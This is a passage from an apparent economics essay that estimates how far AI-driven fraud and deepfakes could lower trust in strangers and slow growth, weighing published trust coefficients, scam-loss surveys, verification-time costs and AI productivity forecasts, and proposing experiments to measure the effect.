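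The same result would appear if good courts made people both more trusting and more productive. Bjørnskov and Méon try to rule this out with instruments such as how cold a country's winters are, arguing that people in cold places once depended on strangers to survive. But in Zak and Knack's data, it was the benefit of enforceable contracts that fell by more than half after adjusting for trust. Because trust and good courts are so closely related, a regression may attribute their effects to whichever is measured better.

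*Is trust the missing root of institutions, education, and development?* (Bjørnskov and Méon, 2013) had reached a similar conclusion about incomes. More trusting countries had less corruption, and more of their adults had attended secondary school. After adjustment for education, the direct effect of trust on income was no longer statistically significant. Bjørnskov and Méon suggest, following Knack and Keefer, that employers in distrustful societies hire through relatives and connections, which makes education less worthwhile.

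Bjørnskov and Méon estimate that one more point of trust raises income per person by between 3.7% and 7.5%. The East German study implied an upper limit of a little over 1% per point after two decades. One reason for the gap is that they compare the income levels countries have reached over their whole histories, so trust had far more time to affect income.

Another possible reason is the instruments. Besides winter temperatures, they used grammar, whether a country has a monarch, and a philosopher's ratings of how attractive its flag is. They explain that flags with maps, writing or weapons tend to belong to younger and poorer countries with difficult beginnings, where trust was low at independence. But a difficult beginning could keep a country poor for many reasons unrelated to trust, so the flag ratings probably exaggerate the effect.

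### Which of these could synthetic content affect?

AI-driven distrust of strangers seems fairly unlikely to reduce delegation inside firms. A chief executive who has worked with a plant manager for ten years knows his record, and a fake video of a politician gives her no reason to doubt him. If Bloom and colleagues are right that delegation depends on trust in particular people, AI would have to make bosses doubt their own staff before they delegated less.

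However, fakes can make someone at headquarters doubt whether a message comes from a manager, and frauds like the faked video meeting in Hong Kong give every company a reason to check payment instructions. A firm might respond by requiring a second person to approve large payments. Bloom and colleagues would count that as less delegation, because the manager could spend less without approval, even if headquarters trusted him as much as before.

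Checking messages would also take up the chief executive's time. In the example with 50 plants, suppose confirming who is calling raises the time for each referred problem from 0.1 to 0.11 units. This extra verification time would reduce the number of plants she can run from 50 to 45, even though she trusts her managers as much as ever. Delegating more would not help her in this model, because the best share to delegate doesn't depend on how long each problem takes.

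A real firm could probably keep the loss much smaller. Calling a manager back on a known number takes a minute, which matters little if the problem takes a day to solve. AI tools that helped her solve problems 10% faster would also cancel the loss. One famous fraud can't show which effect is larger. A useful test would compare how spending limits changed at firms after criminals targeted them with how they changed over the same period at similar firms that weren't targeted.

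Hiring is more exposed, because a firm may never meet someone who applies for a remote job. Employers on Freelancer.com hired almost as many people as before after cover letters became much less useful for judging applicants. But a company that hires a remote accountant gives a stranger a salary and access to its records, so a false identity could cost it far more than a failed coding job.

If faked interviews and certificates became common, companies could insist on meeting applicants in person. This would be inconvenient but affordable for most permanent jobs. They could also hire people their employees already know. Hiring would then work more like it does in the distrustful societies Knack and Keefer described, where connections count for more than education. Good applicants without connections would be the first to miss out on jobs. Over time, young people might also see less reason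 to study, though employers would have to rely on connections for many years before this had much effect on a country's skills.

In trade, AI would probably affect first orders more than repeat orders. Guiso and colleagues distinguish trust in a random member of a group from the trust that two partners build through repeated dealings. An importer who has bought from the same factory for years has the second kind, but one looking for a new supplier may have only photographs, certificates and a video call, all of which AI can fake. Most trade could continue as before while new exporters found it harder to win their first customers, especially if they sold goods whose quality varies.

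The political route depends on trust in strangers, since voters never meet most of the businesses they want to regulate. After a wave of AI scams, they might demand that every online seller register an official identity. In a country with honest officials, this rule could stop much of the fraud without burdening honest sellers much. Where officials take bribes, each new permit requirement gives them another chance to demand one, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. The same loss of trust could therefore do more lasting harm in a country that was already corrupt.

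These changes would also happen at very different speeds, since a company can change its payment rules in a week but courts and schools usually take decades to improve or decline. Bjørnskov and Méon treat a country's trust as constant, so their results don't show how soon courts would suffer if trust fell. If they are right that trust raises productivity mainly through the legal system, a few years of lower trust would do little damage at first, and a country that kept its courts honest might avoid most of the damage.

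## How large the effect could be

Nobody can yet forecast how AI will change trust, but published estimates, if they are right, can be used to calculate how much a given fall would slow growth. The calculations below illustrate two cases. In the first, AI lowers a country's trust share by 4 percentage points, about as much as the American share fell between 1980 and 2015 in Roth's data (3.8 points). In the second, AI lowers it by 10 points, slightly less than the 12-point American decline since 1972. No survey has yet shown that AI caused a fall of either size.

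### What the published coefficients imply

The table applies four constant trust coefficients to both falls. Its last column shows how much smaller the economy would be if the slowdown lasted twenty years.

| Trust coefficient | Change in yearly growth, 4-point fall | Change in yearly growth, 10-point fall | Output after 20 years, 4-point fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.082 (Knack and Keefer) | −0.33 points | −0.82 points | 6% lower |
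| 0.063 (Zak and Knack) | −0.25 points | −0.63 points | 5% lower |
| 0.03 (about half as large) | −0.12 points | −0.30 points | 2% lower |
| 0 (the critics' strongest claim) | 0 | 0 | no change |

With the figure in the top row, a 10-point fall in trust would cut a country's growth from 2% a year to 1.2%, leaving it about 15% poorer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. By the same arithmetic, the decline in American trust since 1972 now lowers US growth by about one percentage point a year. That is possible, but it would make trust one of the most important influences on the American economy.

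These slowdowns also reach their full size only after trust has finished falling. If the trust share fell by 4 points evenly over ten years, a coefficient of 0.03 would imply an average slowdown of about 0.06 points during that decade, half the full 0.12.

A study of the whole field gives some support to the row of zeros. *Social Capital and Economic Growth* (Xue, Reed and van Aert, 2024) combined 957 estimates from 83 studies. About a third of the estimates used measures based mostly on trust, and the rest used other kinds of social capital, such as membership in associations, or a mixture. Xue and colleagues found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals prefer to publish large, positive results. Correcting for it cut the average effect by half or more. Their preferred estimate of the average was very small and not statistically significant.

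Trust may still have an effect in some places even though the average is near zero. The estimated true effects ranged from large and negative to large and positive, and in the version published in 2025, Xue and colleagues call this variation their main finding. They could not explain it, so we can't use their results to tell where a particular country would fall in that range. They also had to convert all the estimates into correlations to compare them, so their average can't replace the coefficients in the table. About 70% of the estimates came from regressions with no correction for reverse causality or omitted variables. Averaging them makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the errors they share.

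### Why the starting level matters

On Roth's curve, a fall from an old trust share to a new one has this effect:

change in yearly growth = 0.119 × (new − old) − 0.00134 × (new² − old²)

A 4-point fall from the American average of 39.8% leaves a trust share of 35.8%. The first term is then −0.476 and the second is +0.405, so growth slows by 0.07 percentage points. The loss is small because the United States is near the flat top of the curve. Roth's equation predicts growth of 2.64% a year at the peak, where the trust share is 44.4%, and 2.54% where it is 35.5%.

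But 39.8% is an average for 1980 to 2015, and Americans are less trusting now. If the trust share starts at 34%, which Pew found in 2023–24, the same 4-point fall slows growth by 0.13 points. If it starts at 24.8%, the General Social Survey's 2024 figure, growth slows by 0.23 points. That survey's "it depends" option probably makes 24.8% too low for this purpose, but the choice of survey changes the estimated slowdown by almost three quarters.

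On the curve, a larger fall in trust reduces growth disproportionately more, because each lost point takes the country further from the peak. The table shows the effect of a 10-point fall from three starting levels. For comparison, the trust share is about 20% in Panama and 65% in Denmark. The last column uses Roth's fixed-effects estimate.

| Fall in trust share | Change in yearly growth, peak at 44.4% | Change in yearly growth, peak at 33.3% |
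| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% to 10% | −0.79 points | −0.44 points |
| 39.8% to 29.8% | −0.26 points | +0.04 points |
| 65% to 55% | +0.42 points | +0.64 points |

On the preferred curve, a 10-point fall in trust in the United States would reduce growth nearly four times as much as a 4-point fall. On the other curve, a 10-point fall would not reduce growth. On both curves, countries that already have little trust have the worst growth prospects. If AI reduced trust by the same amount everywhere, Panama would lose far more growth than the United States.

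The gain for Denmark is much less certain, and the curve is not evidence that deepfakes would help the Danish economy. Roth attributes the downward slope to complacency and lobbying, which fake videos are unlikely to reduce.

### One-off loss or permanent slowdown

Algan and Cahuc's results describe how rich countries are, so they have to be converted before anyone can compare them with a growth coefficient. In their column for VoxEU, France and the United Kingdom would each have had a GDP about 5% higher with Sweden's inherited trust. Suppose that a fall in trust had the opposite effect and made an economy 5% smaller over twenty years:

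5% ÷ 20 years = 0.25 points a year

The yearly figure depends on the assumption that the loss builds up over twenty years. If the same loss took ten years, growth would be 0.5 percentage points slower, and if it took fifty years, 0.1 points slower. A slow loss seems more likely, because Algan and Cahuc measured attitudes that families had taken abroad at least 25 years before the incomes those attitudes were meant to explain.

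A 5% loss of income probably corresponds to the larger of the two assumed falls in trust, 10 points. When two ancestral countries differ by 10 points in trust, their American descendants differ by only about 4.6. At $239 of income per point of inherited trust, a 10-point fall in a country's trust share corresponds to about $1,100 a person, or 5% of French income in 2000. A 4-point fall corresponds to about 2%, or 0.1 percentage points of growth a year over twenty years. That is close to the 0.12 points in the table of coefficients, although Eder's replication casts doubt on the $239 estimate.

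It is safer to treat all these losses as level effects, meaning that they lower income but don't permanently slow growth. Algan and Cahuc gave no reason to think the gap keeps widening after trust stops changing, and growth usually recovers in Zak and Knack's model too.

Roth's regression also implies a level effect, although its results are about growth. It finds that poorer countries grow faster when trust, education and investment prices are the same. An economy that is 1% poorer grows about 0.013 points a year faster. So when a loss of trust makes a country fall behind, its lower income gradually pushes growth back up. The gap stops widening when the two forces balance:

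final gap in income = initial slowdown ÷ 0.013

For the American slowdown of 0.07 points, the final gap is about 5%, but half of it takes more than fifty years to appear.

| After the 4-point fall from 39.8% | Growth recovers as income falls behind | Slowdown never ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 1.2% poorer | 1.4% poorer |
| 50 years | 2.6% poorer | 3.5% poorer |
| Eventually | about 5% poorer | no limit |

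The choice between the two readings hardly matters over twenty years. A forecast for the end of the century would depend on that choice and on the assumption that AI's effect on trust lasts that long.

### How much money AI scams take

A different approach starts with losses people can count directly, such as stolen money and time spent checking. If these were enormous, the larger coefficients would be more believable.

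The best survey of American scam losses comes from the polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, an anti-fraud coalition. Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports that 6% of American adults, or about 15 million people, lost an estimated total of $68 billion to scams in 2025. The full results are in Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026).

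The $68 billion estimate is uncertain because Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults, of whom only about 300 were victims. Each victim represents about 50,000 Americans, so one respondent who lost $100,000 would add about $5 billion to the total. Half of the victims Gallup heard about lost $500 or less, while the average loss was $5,578, so a few very large losses make up much of the money. The figure includes money that victims later got back, though two thirds of them recovered nothing. It also counts only each household's most expensive scam, so it leaves out any others.

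Official totals are lower because most victims never report to a federal agency. The FBI's complaint center recorded $20.9 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials told Congress that the agency received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

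Estimates that allow for unreported fraud are much higher. The FTC estimates that fraud cost up to $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams* (2026) gets its figure by multiplying the FBI's total for 2025 by about seven.

AI accounts for a small part of these sums. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. More than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams made up $632 million of that. In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams reportedly involved AI or a deepfake. If those scams cost the average amount, they account for about $8 billion of the $68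 billion.

The table compares these figures with American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year.

| Source | Total losses | Share of output | Losses linked to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC, reported fraud, 2025 | $15.9 billion | 0.05% | not given |
| FBI, reported online crime, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 0.07% | $0.9 billion |
| Gallup, survey, 2025 | $68 billion | 0.23% | about $8 billion, if average in size |
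| Consumer Federation of America, scaled up, 2025 | $148 billion | 0.5% | $6.3 billion |
| FTC, upper estimate, 2024 | $196 billion | 0.65% | not given |

Both the FBI and Gallup warn that these figures may understate AI's role, since a victim may never learn that a voice or website was AI-generated. The figures could also overstate the harm AI has added, because a criminal who used a chatbot to write his emails might have stolen the same money without it.

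### Why stolen money is mostly a transfer

Even the full $68 billion would not reduce output by that amount. Output is what an economy produces, and theft only transfers money. If a scammer takes $500 from a retired teacher, she can buy $500 less and he can buy $500 more. She is worse off, but the country's factories and offices can produce as much as before.

When a scammer lives abroad, the theft makes the victim's country poorer. Criminals in Southeast Asia run many of the investment scams that use cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security, so much of the money Americans lose to these scams leaves the United States. American output need not fall by the amount lost, however, and for the world as a whole the money has only changed hands.

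Fraud does use up some real resources, because scammers could be doing useful work and banks and police have to employ people to deal with them. Nearly half of the affected households in Gallup's survey described the loss as a moderate or severe hardship, and such a loss may make it harder for them to keep a job or a working car.

Fraud can also prevent honest sales. Gallup reports that a woman who had been cheated by a fake advertisement later found the jewelry she wanted for her daughter on another website, but was too afraid to buy it. If that seller was honest, both of them lost something that no fraud statistic includes, though the loss was small if she bought similar jewelry in a shop. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs consumer protection at the FTC, described this kind of damage when he said that fraud prevents "markets from operating efficiently" (FTC (2026)), but he did not estimate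 its size. Gallup interviewed only 20 people, too few to show how common such wariness is.

Fraud losses also have to keep rising to slow growth for more than a year. If AI scams destroyed $8 billion of output every year, the economy would be about 0.03% smaller, but its growth rate would return to normal after the first year. To slow growth by 0.07 points every year for two decades, as Roth's curve implies for the 4-point fall, the yearly damage would have to rise by about $20 billion each year, reaching about $400 billion in today's economy. AI fraud may grow quickly, but the damage would have to reach about fifty times the original $8 billion, and all of it would have to be lost output rather than money transferred from victims to scammers.

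### The price of checking time

Time spent checking is a real cost, because the hours are gone and nobody else receives them. Suppose that synthetic content made every worker spend an extra five minutes a day confirming that messages, callers and documents were genuine:

5 minutes ÷ 480 minutes in an eight-hour day = about 1% of working time

In Bjørnskov and Méon's productivity formula, labor has a weight of 0.6, so 1% less working time would lower output by about 0.6% at first. With less labor, firms would eventually want fewer machines and buildings too, and the loss would approach 1%. In the United States, a loss of 0.6% to 1% is about $190 billion to $310 billion a year, many times the known losses to AI scams.

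The five minutes are an assumption, and probably a high one. Americans do a lot of checking. In Gallup's survey, 41% said that someone tried to scam them every day. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes people screening calls and wondering whether an urgent request from a phone company is real. About 18% search online to check whether a message is valid, according to WTOP's *Survey Nearly Half of Americans Receive Scam Messages Every Day* (2026). The FBI's complaint center advises people to confirm surprising videos and images through reliable news sources or official channels before they respond (IC3). But these sources give no figure for how long any of this takes.

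A rough estimate to fill the gap gives a smaller number. If 41% of workers spent half a minute a day on a scam attempt, the average across all workers would be about 12 seconds, or 0.04% of the working day. Some jobs need far more time. An accountant told Gallup that when her office wires money, a second person has to phone the receiving company to confirm the details. If one worker in twenty handled payments, hiring or new suppliers and spent an extra 20 minutes a day on such calls, the average would rise by one minute. That is 0.2% of working time and between 0.1% and 0.2% of output.

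Several other things would reduce the cost to GDP. People do much of their checking outside work hours, when it doesn't reduce production. Offices already confirmed wire transfers before generative AI, so only the additional time counts. Software that filters out scams may also save some of this time. One minute per worker therefore seems a more reasonable guess than five, though no one has measured either.

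Like fraud, checking lowers the level of output but doesn't permanently slow growth. If the extra five minutes became normal over ten years, annual growth would be about 0.06 to 0.1 percentage points lower during those years and then return to its previous rate.

### Comparing the two approaches

The estimates based on trust and the ones based on countable costs overlap only at the low end.

| Illustration | Reduction in output |
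| --- | --- |
| **4-point fall in trust, after 20 years** | |
| Coefficient of 0.082 | 6% |
| Coefficient of 0.063 | 5% |
| Coefficient of 0.03 | 2% |
| Roth's curve, from 39.8% | 1.2% |
| Coefficient of zero | none |
| **Costs that can be counted** | |
| AI scams, if all the stolen money were lost output | up to 0.03% |
| One extra minute of checking per worker per day | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Five extra minutes of checking per worker per day | 0.6% to 1% |

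Checking alone would produce the 6% loss in the first row only if every worker spent about half an hour a day on it. The loss on Roth's curve would require about six minutes a day. Half an hour is hard to imagine for most jobs, since a nurse or a bricklayer, for example, deals with few messages that anyone would want to fake.

The countable costs leave out business that never happens because people are wary. For example, an investor may keep her savings in the bank, a manufacturer may not try a new supplier, or a start-up may fail to get its first customer. The coefficients may include these losses, but they may also include the benefits of honest officials, good courts and other things that tend to accompany trust, which fakes would leave in place. So the true cost of a 4-point fall in trust could be well above the countable costs but well below the estimates in the first two rows.

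Adding the two halves of the table would be a mistake, because the coefficients probably already include some of the cost of checking. If people check more but trust strangers as much as before, only the lower half applies.

### Which assumption matters most

A 4-point fall in trust and a coefficient of 0.03 give a slowdown in growth of 0.12 points. Changing only the coefficient, from zero to Knack and Keefer's 0.082, gives a slowdown of 0 to 0.33 points. Changing only the fall in trust, from 1 point to 10, gives 0.03 to 0.30. The two ranges are almost equally wide, but the coefficient is the bigger problem because even its sign is in doubt. On Roth's two curves, the same 10-point fall in the United States either slows growth by a quarter of a point or raises it very slightly.

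Gallup's figures help a little in estimating how far trust could fall. If 6% of adults lose money to scams each year and 12% of those scams involve AI, about 0.7% of adults lose money to AI scams each year. Over ten years that is at most 7% of adults, and fewer in practice, because many people fall victim more than once. With the same invented loss of 20 points of trust per victim as before, the national trust share would fall by no more than 1.4 points. With a coefficient of 0.03, annual growth would be at most about 0.04 percentage points lower. AI fraud would have to become several times more common to lower the trust share by 4 points through its victims alone.

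## Whether growth data could reveal the effect

Even if a 4-point fall in trust slowed growth by 0.12 percentage points a year, economists might never detect the slowdown in growth data, because growth varies much more than that for other reasons, including the benefits of AI.

### How much data it would take

In Roth's 75 countries, income per person grew by an average of 1.65% a year. Five-year growth rates ranged from −2.79% in Argentina in the late 1980s to 7.56% in Benin in 2011–15, with a standard deviation of 1.59 percentage points. Within a typical country, the trust share has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. With a coefficient of 0.06, a change in trust of that size would change growth by 0.23 points, about a seventh of growth's standard deviation.

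Researchers can find such a small effect if they have enough observations, because the other influences on growth tend to average out. Each observation here is a country-period, meaning one country's growth over five years. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when an effect is real. A standard approximation gives the number of observations they need:

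country-periods needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of growth ÷ (coefficient × standard deviation of trust))²

For a coefficient of 0.06, this is

(2.8 × 1.59 ÷ (0.06 × 3.8))² ≈ 380

Roth has 392 country-periods, just enough to detect a coefficient of 0.06. He found no significant straight-line relationship, which is mild evidence against a coefficient of that size that applies everywhere. This result provides little evidence about a coefficient of 0.03, which would take about 1,500 country-periods to detect.

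Finding AI's effect is harder. The 3.8 points include changes in trust from every cause, but researchers can detect AI's effect only if it differs between countries. If AI lowered trust by 4 points everywhere, comparing countries would not reveal the effect. If it lowered trust by 3 points in half of them and 5 points in the other half, its effect would have a standard deviation of 1 point across countries. The table shows how much data researchers would need in that case.

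| Trust coefficient | Country-periods needed, trust varies by 3.8 points | Country-periods needed, trust varies by 1 point | Years needed with 75 countries, trust varies by 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.082 | about 200 | about 2,900 | about 200 |
| 0.06 | about 380 | about 5,500 | about 370 |
| 0.03 | about 1,500 | about 22,000 | about 1,500 |

The formula doesn't adjust for other influences on growth. The variables in Roth's fixed-effects regression together explain about a third of the variation in growth, so adjusting for them might reduce the number of observations needed from 5,500 to about 3,600. But the formula also treats every country-period as independent, even though a global recession hits most countries at once. And it assumes that surveys measure trust without error. If sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.4 points and AI's effect varies by only 1 point, researchers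 would need about three times as many observations, or more than 16,000.

Comparing one country with its own past is no easier. Even if its five-year growth rates had a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point, researchers would need data from about 1,100 five-year periods before the fall in trust and another 1,100 after it to detect a slowdown of 0.12 percentage points.

Growth data would be more useful if AI damaged trust in some countries but not in others. If half the countries in Roth's sample lost 10 points of trust and the rest lost none, the changes in trust would have a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers could then detect a coefficient of 0.06 with about 220 country-periods, which 75 countries would supply in 15 years. They would still have to show that the two groups did not differ in other ways.

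### How AI's benefits could hide the cost

AI's effect on productivity could easily keep trust and growth from moving together, because the people who use AI most at work may also see the most synthetic content. In the example below, the true trust coefficient is 0.03 and all the other numbers are invented.

| | Country that uses AI heavily | Country that uses AI lightly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in trust share | 4 points | 1 point |
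| Growth lost through lower trust | −0.12 points | −0.03 points |
| Growth gained through productivity | +0.50 points | +0.20 points |
| Net change in growth | +0.38 points | +0.17 points |

The first country loses 3 more points of trust but grows 0.21 points faster. In a regression on countries like these, each lost point of trust would appear to *raise* growth by 0.07 points. Adjusting for AI use would help only if researchers could find countries that used AI equally but differed in exposure to fakes.

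Countries that adopt AI quickly may already have been growing faster. Across 20 rich economies, AI adoption accounts for 31% of the variation in productivity growth between 2018 and 2023, according to *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026). Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain much of the pattern.

### How much economists expect AI to add

Economists' estimates of how much AI raises productivity differ by far more than lost trust is likely to slow growth. Without a more exact figure, they can't subtract AI's contribution from growth and look for a shortfall.

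MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces one disagreement to the numbers that economists put into the same formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labor's share of income

Daron Acemoglu multiplies 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which gives 6.8%. Their result is about ten times as large because they chose higher values for all four assumptions, and the differences multiply.

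*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar calculation to estimate a gain of about 20% over a decade. It assumes that models will keep improving at their recent pace, so that AI raises productivity by an average of 175% in the tasks it affects. The calculation has no separate factor for tasks that aren't worth automating. If only 23% of the affected tasks were worth automating, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain would fall to less than 5%.

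Most estimates from international organizations fall between these extremes. The OECD said in December 2026 that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). An OECD study of the G7 countries, quoted in Conversable Economist's *ai and future growth* (2026), gives 0.2 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and up to 1.3 points with fast adoption and more capable AI. Labor productivity in those countries grew by only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023.

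*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, covers a much wider range. Without AI, American GDP in the model grows by 2% a year. With AI, it grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030, depending on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. The paper gives no probabilities for these scenarios.

The table compares these estimates with the effect of a 4-point fall in trust. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some estimates are for productivity and others for GDP, and they cover different countries and periods.

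| Estimate | Change in yearly growth |
| --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 points |
| OECD, December 2026 | +0.2 to +0.6 points |
| OECD, G7 study | +0.2 to +1.3 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | about +1.8 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, growth in 2030 | +0.4, +3.4 or +13.4 points |
| 4-point fall in trust, coefficient of 0.03 | −0.12 points |
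| 4-point fall in trust, coefficients from 0 to 0.082 | 0 to −0.33 points |

A 4-point fall in trust could cancel AI's entire contribution to productivity growth if Acemoglu is right, but would take away only a small part of it if most of the others are right.

Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by 0.61 points, about five times the 0.12-point loss from distrust. Suppose productivity would have grown by 1.5% a year without AI and actually grows by 1.8%. An economist who accepts Acemoglu's estimate would have expected 1.57% and would see no shortfall. One who accepts Aghion and Bunel's estimate would have expected 2.18% and could blame distrust for the 0.38-point shortfall, when that estimate may have been too high.

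Surveys of economists don't narrow the range much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from 69 economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year. The underlying paper compares this with typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. When the economists assumed very rapid progress in AI, their median forecast for 2050 rose to 3.5%, and they gave an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%.

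### Gains that are already hard to see

Even a fairly large change in growth is difficult to attribute to AI. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022 (Syverson, 2026). That acceleration of 0.7 points is about six times the slowdown of 0.12 points, yet economists still can't say how much of it AI caused. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity seems small so far, and that the acceleration mostly began before generative AI spread.

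Syverson also compared sectors of the economy and found that productivity growth rose more in those that had adopted AI most, but the relationship was too weak for him to rule out chance. Leaving out retail, which became much more productive while using little AI, more than doubles the correlation. If one sector can change the result this much, comparing sectors is unlikely to reveal a smaller effect from lost trust.

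Economic statistics may also misstate AI's benefits for years. Companies have to train staff and redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. Statisticians count the cost of this work but usually not the value of the know-how it creates, so they understate productivity at first and overstate it later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson, who studied it with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, reports that the early phase can last well over a decade. An economist could mistake the early dip for harm from distrust, and the later rise could hide real harm.

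Spending on AI also distorts growth data. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to measure how much the boom had raised American demand. He estimated that data centers had made GDP about 0.3% larger by the third quarter of 2026. The effect was small because he assumed that three quarters of the extra investment was imported. Adding the rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. If investment and share prices both fell back, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Furman did not include higher productivity, and he calls the signs of it "debatable and not large."

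Half a point in one year is about four times the slowdown expected from the fall in trust. If the boom ended just as surveys recorded a drop in trust, the drop might appear to have caused the slower growth.

### Giving some regions protection first

A more promising study would compare places that share the same boom but differ in their exposure to fakes. Suppose a government required phone companies to block suspected voice-cloning scams and banks to confirm unusual transfers, and a lottery decided which regions got these protections two years early. Researchers would then calculate

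effect of protection = change in early regions − change in late regions

If the trust share fell by 1 point in the early regions and 3 points in the late ones, the protections would have prevented a loss of 2 points. A stock market boom that affected both groups equally would not change this estimate.

Researchers could also study an AI tool that launches in some regions before others, as Freelancer.com's writing tool reached some members first. But a new tool can raise productivity as well as produce fakes, so researchers could measure only the combined effect on output. Protections against fraud are better to study because they reduce the fakes and leave people free to use AI at work.

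Even this study should not rely on regional GDP. With a coefficient of 0.03, preventing a 2-point loss of trust would raise growth by only 0.06 points. If regional growth varies as much as Roth's national figures, researchers would need more than 11,000 five-year observations in each group to detect that difference. They could learn more from outcomes that respond sooner, such as first orders from unfamiliar suppliers, remote hiring and investment in new firms. Measuring trust would also take large surveys. Detecting a 2-point difference in one survey requires about 9,000 people in each group. Comparing changes over time, with different people surveyed before and after, requires about 18,000 people per group in each survey.

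The comparison would understate the benefit of protection if people in the protected regions still heard about scams elsewhere. It could overstate the effect of trust, because the protections would also save people money directly. Researchers would therefore need to record fraud losses and the time the new checks take.

If trust fell less in the early regions and their businesses also dealt more with strangers, the results would support the view that lost trust harms the economy. If trust in the late regions held up just as well, or fell and then recovered without help, people would seem to be adapting. If trust fell more in the late regions but business with strangers did not, the results would support critics who doubt that trust affects growth, provided the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters. A clear effect on business would weaken the critics' position by supplying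 the causal evidence they say is missing.

### Months of fakes instead of a few minutes

Experiments on synthetic content have mostly lasted minutes. A better one would run for six months on a social media feed that the researchers control. They would randomly assign consenting volunteers to see either more or fewer convincing fakes. A third group could see the same fakes as the first and also learn how to check them. For ethical reasons, the researchers would have to warn everyone in advance that some content might be false, which could make the comparison group warier too.

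Afterwards, every participant would answer a trust question and play the trust game with a stranger for real money. Half would get the question in its standard wording and half in the "cannot be trusted" version, to show whether the fakes had lowered people's opinion of strangers or only made them more cautious.

The game could detect a smaller change than the survey question because players can send any amount, whereas the question has only two answers. Suppose players receive $5 and the amounts they send have a standard deviation of $1.50. With 3,600 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of 10 cents:

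16 × 1.50² ÷ 0.10² = 3,600

The researchers should ask players how much they expect to get back, since someone may send less because she dislikes risk, not because she thinks the stranger is dishonest. They should also repeat all the measurements a year later and track who drops out, because the people who found the fakes most upsetting might leave early, which would make the effect look too small.

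A lasting fall in both the trust people report in surveys and the money they send would support those who expect serious damage, although it would not show that growth suffers. If both measures recovered within a year or never fell, or if the group that learned to check did well, that would support those who expect people to adapt.

The trust people report in surveys might also fall while they send strangers as much money as before. Critics of the trust research could then argue that a coefficient based on survey answers poorly predicts AI's effect on business. If reported trust and the amount of money sent both fell, that criticism would be weaker, but the doubts about reverse causality would remain.

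### Counting checks, contracts and spending limits

Researchers could also study how firms behave instead of measuring GDP. Firms that trust people less might do more checks, write longer contracts, give managers less freedom or use escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. A large company makes thousands of such decisions a year, so researchers wouldn't have to wait decades for enough data.

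The most useful comparison is between new and established suppliers, because fakes should make a company warier mainly of suppliers it has never met. If companies become more cautious toward both, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a new law.

AI complicates some of these measures because it also makes precautions easier to take. A lawyer who can draft ten extra pages in a minute may add them whether or not she trusts the other side.

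| Measure | Change that would suggest more distrust | Another possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | More staff time for each new customer or supplier | New legal requirements |
| Contract length | Longer contracts with new partners only | AI makes unfamiliar contracts cheaper to draft |
| Escrow | More first orders use it, although fees are unchanged | Websites make it the default |
| Delegation | Managers can spend less without approval | Software takes over the decision |

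Prices can help separate these explanations. If firms use more escrow when the fee falls, they are probably responding to the lower price. If they use more at the same fee, they probably see more risk.

The records should include deals that never happen:

cost of distrust = extra checks × cost of each + lost deals × value lost per deal

Suppose a company checks 1,000 new suppliers a year at an extra cost of $40 each, and turns down 20 good ones that would each have saved it $3,000. The checks cost $40,000 and the lost deals $60,000, so counting only the checks would miss most of the cost. To estimate the lost deals, researchers could ask companies to approve a random sample of the small, low-risk orders they would normally reject, and see how many go well.

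More expensive checks and fewer first orders would support the people who expect a noticeable slowdown. If checks got cheaper and first orders held steady, the evidence would favor those who expect markets to adapt, even if the trust share had fallen.

The total cost of a 4-point fall in trust, including lost deals, would matter most to critics of the trust research. If it came to 0.3% of output instead of the 5% that Zak and Knack's coefficient implies, that coefficient would probably be measuring a lot besides trust. If it came to 3% or 4%, the early estimates would be much easier to believe than they are now.
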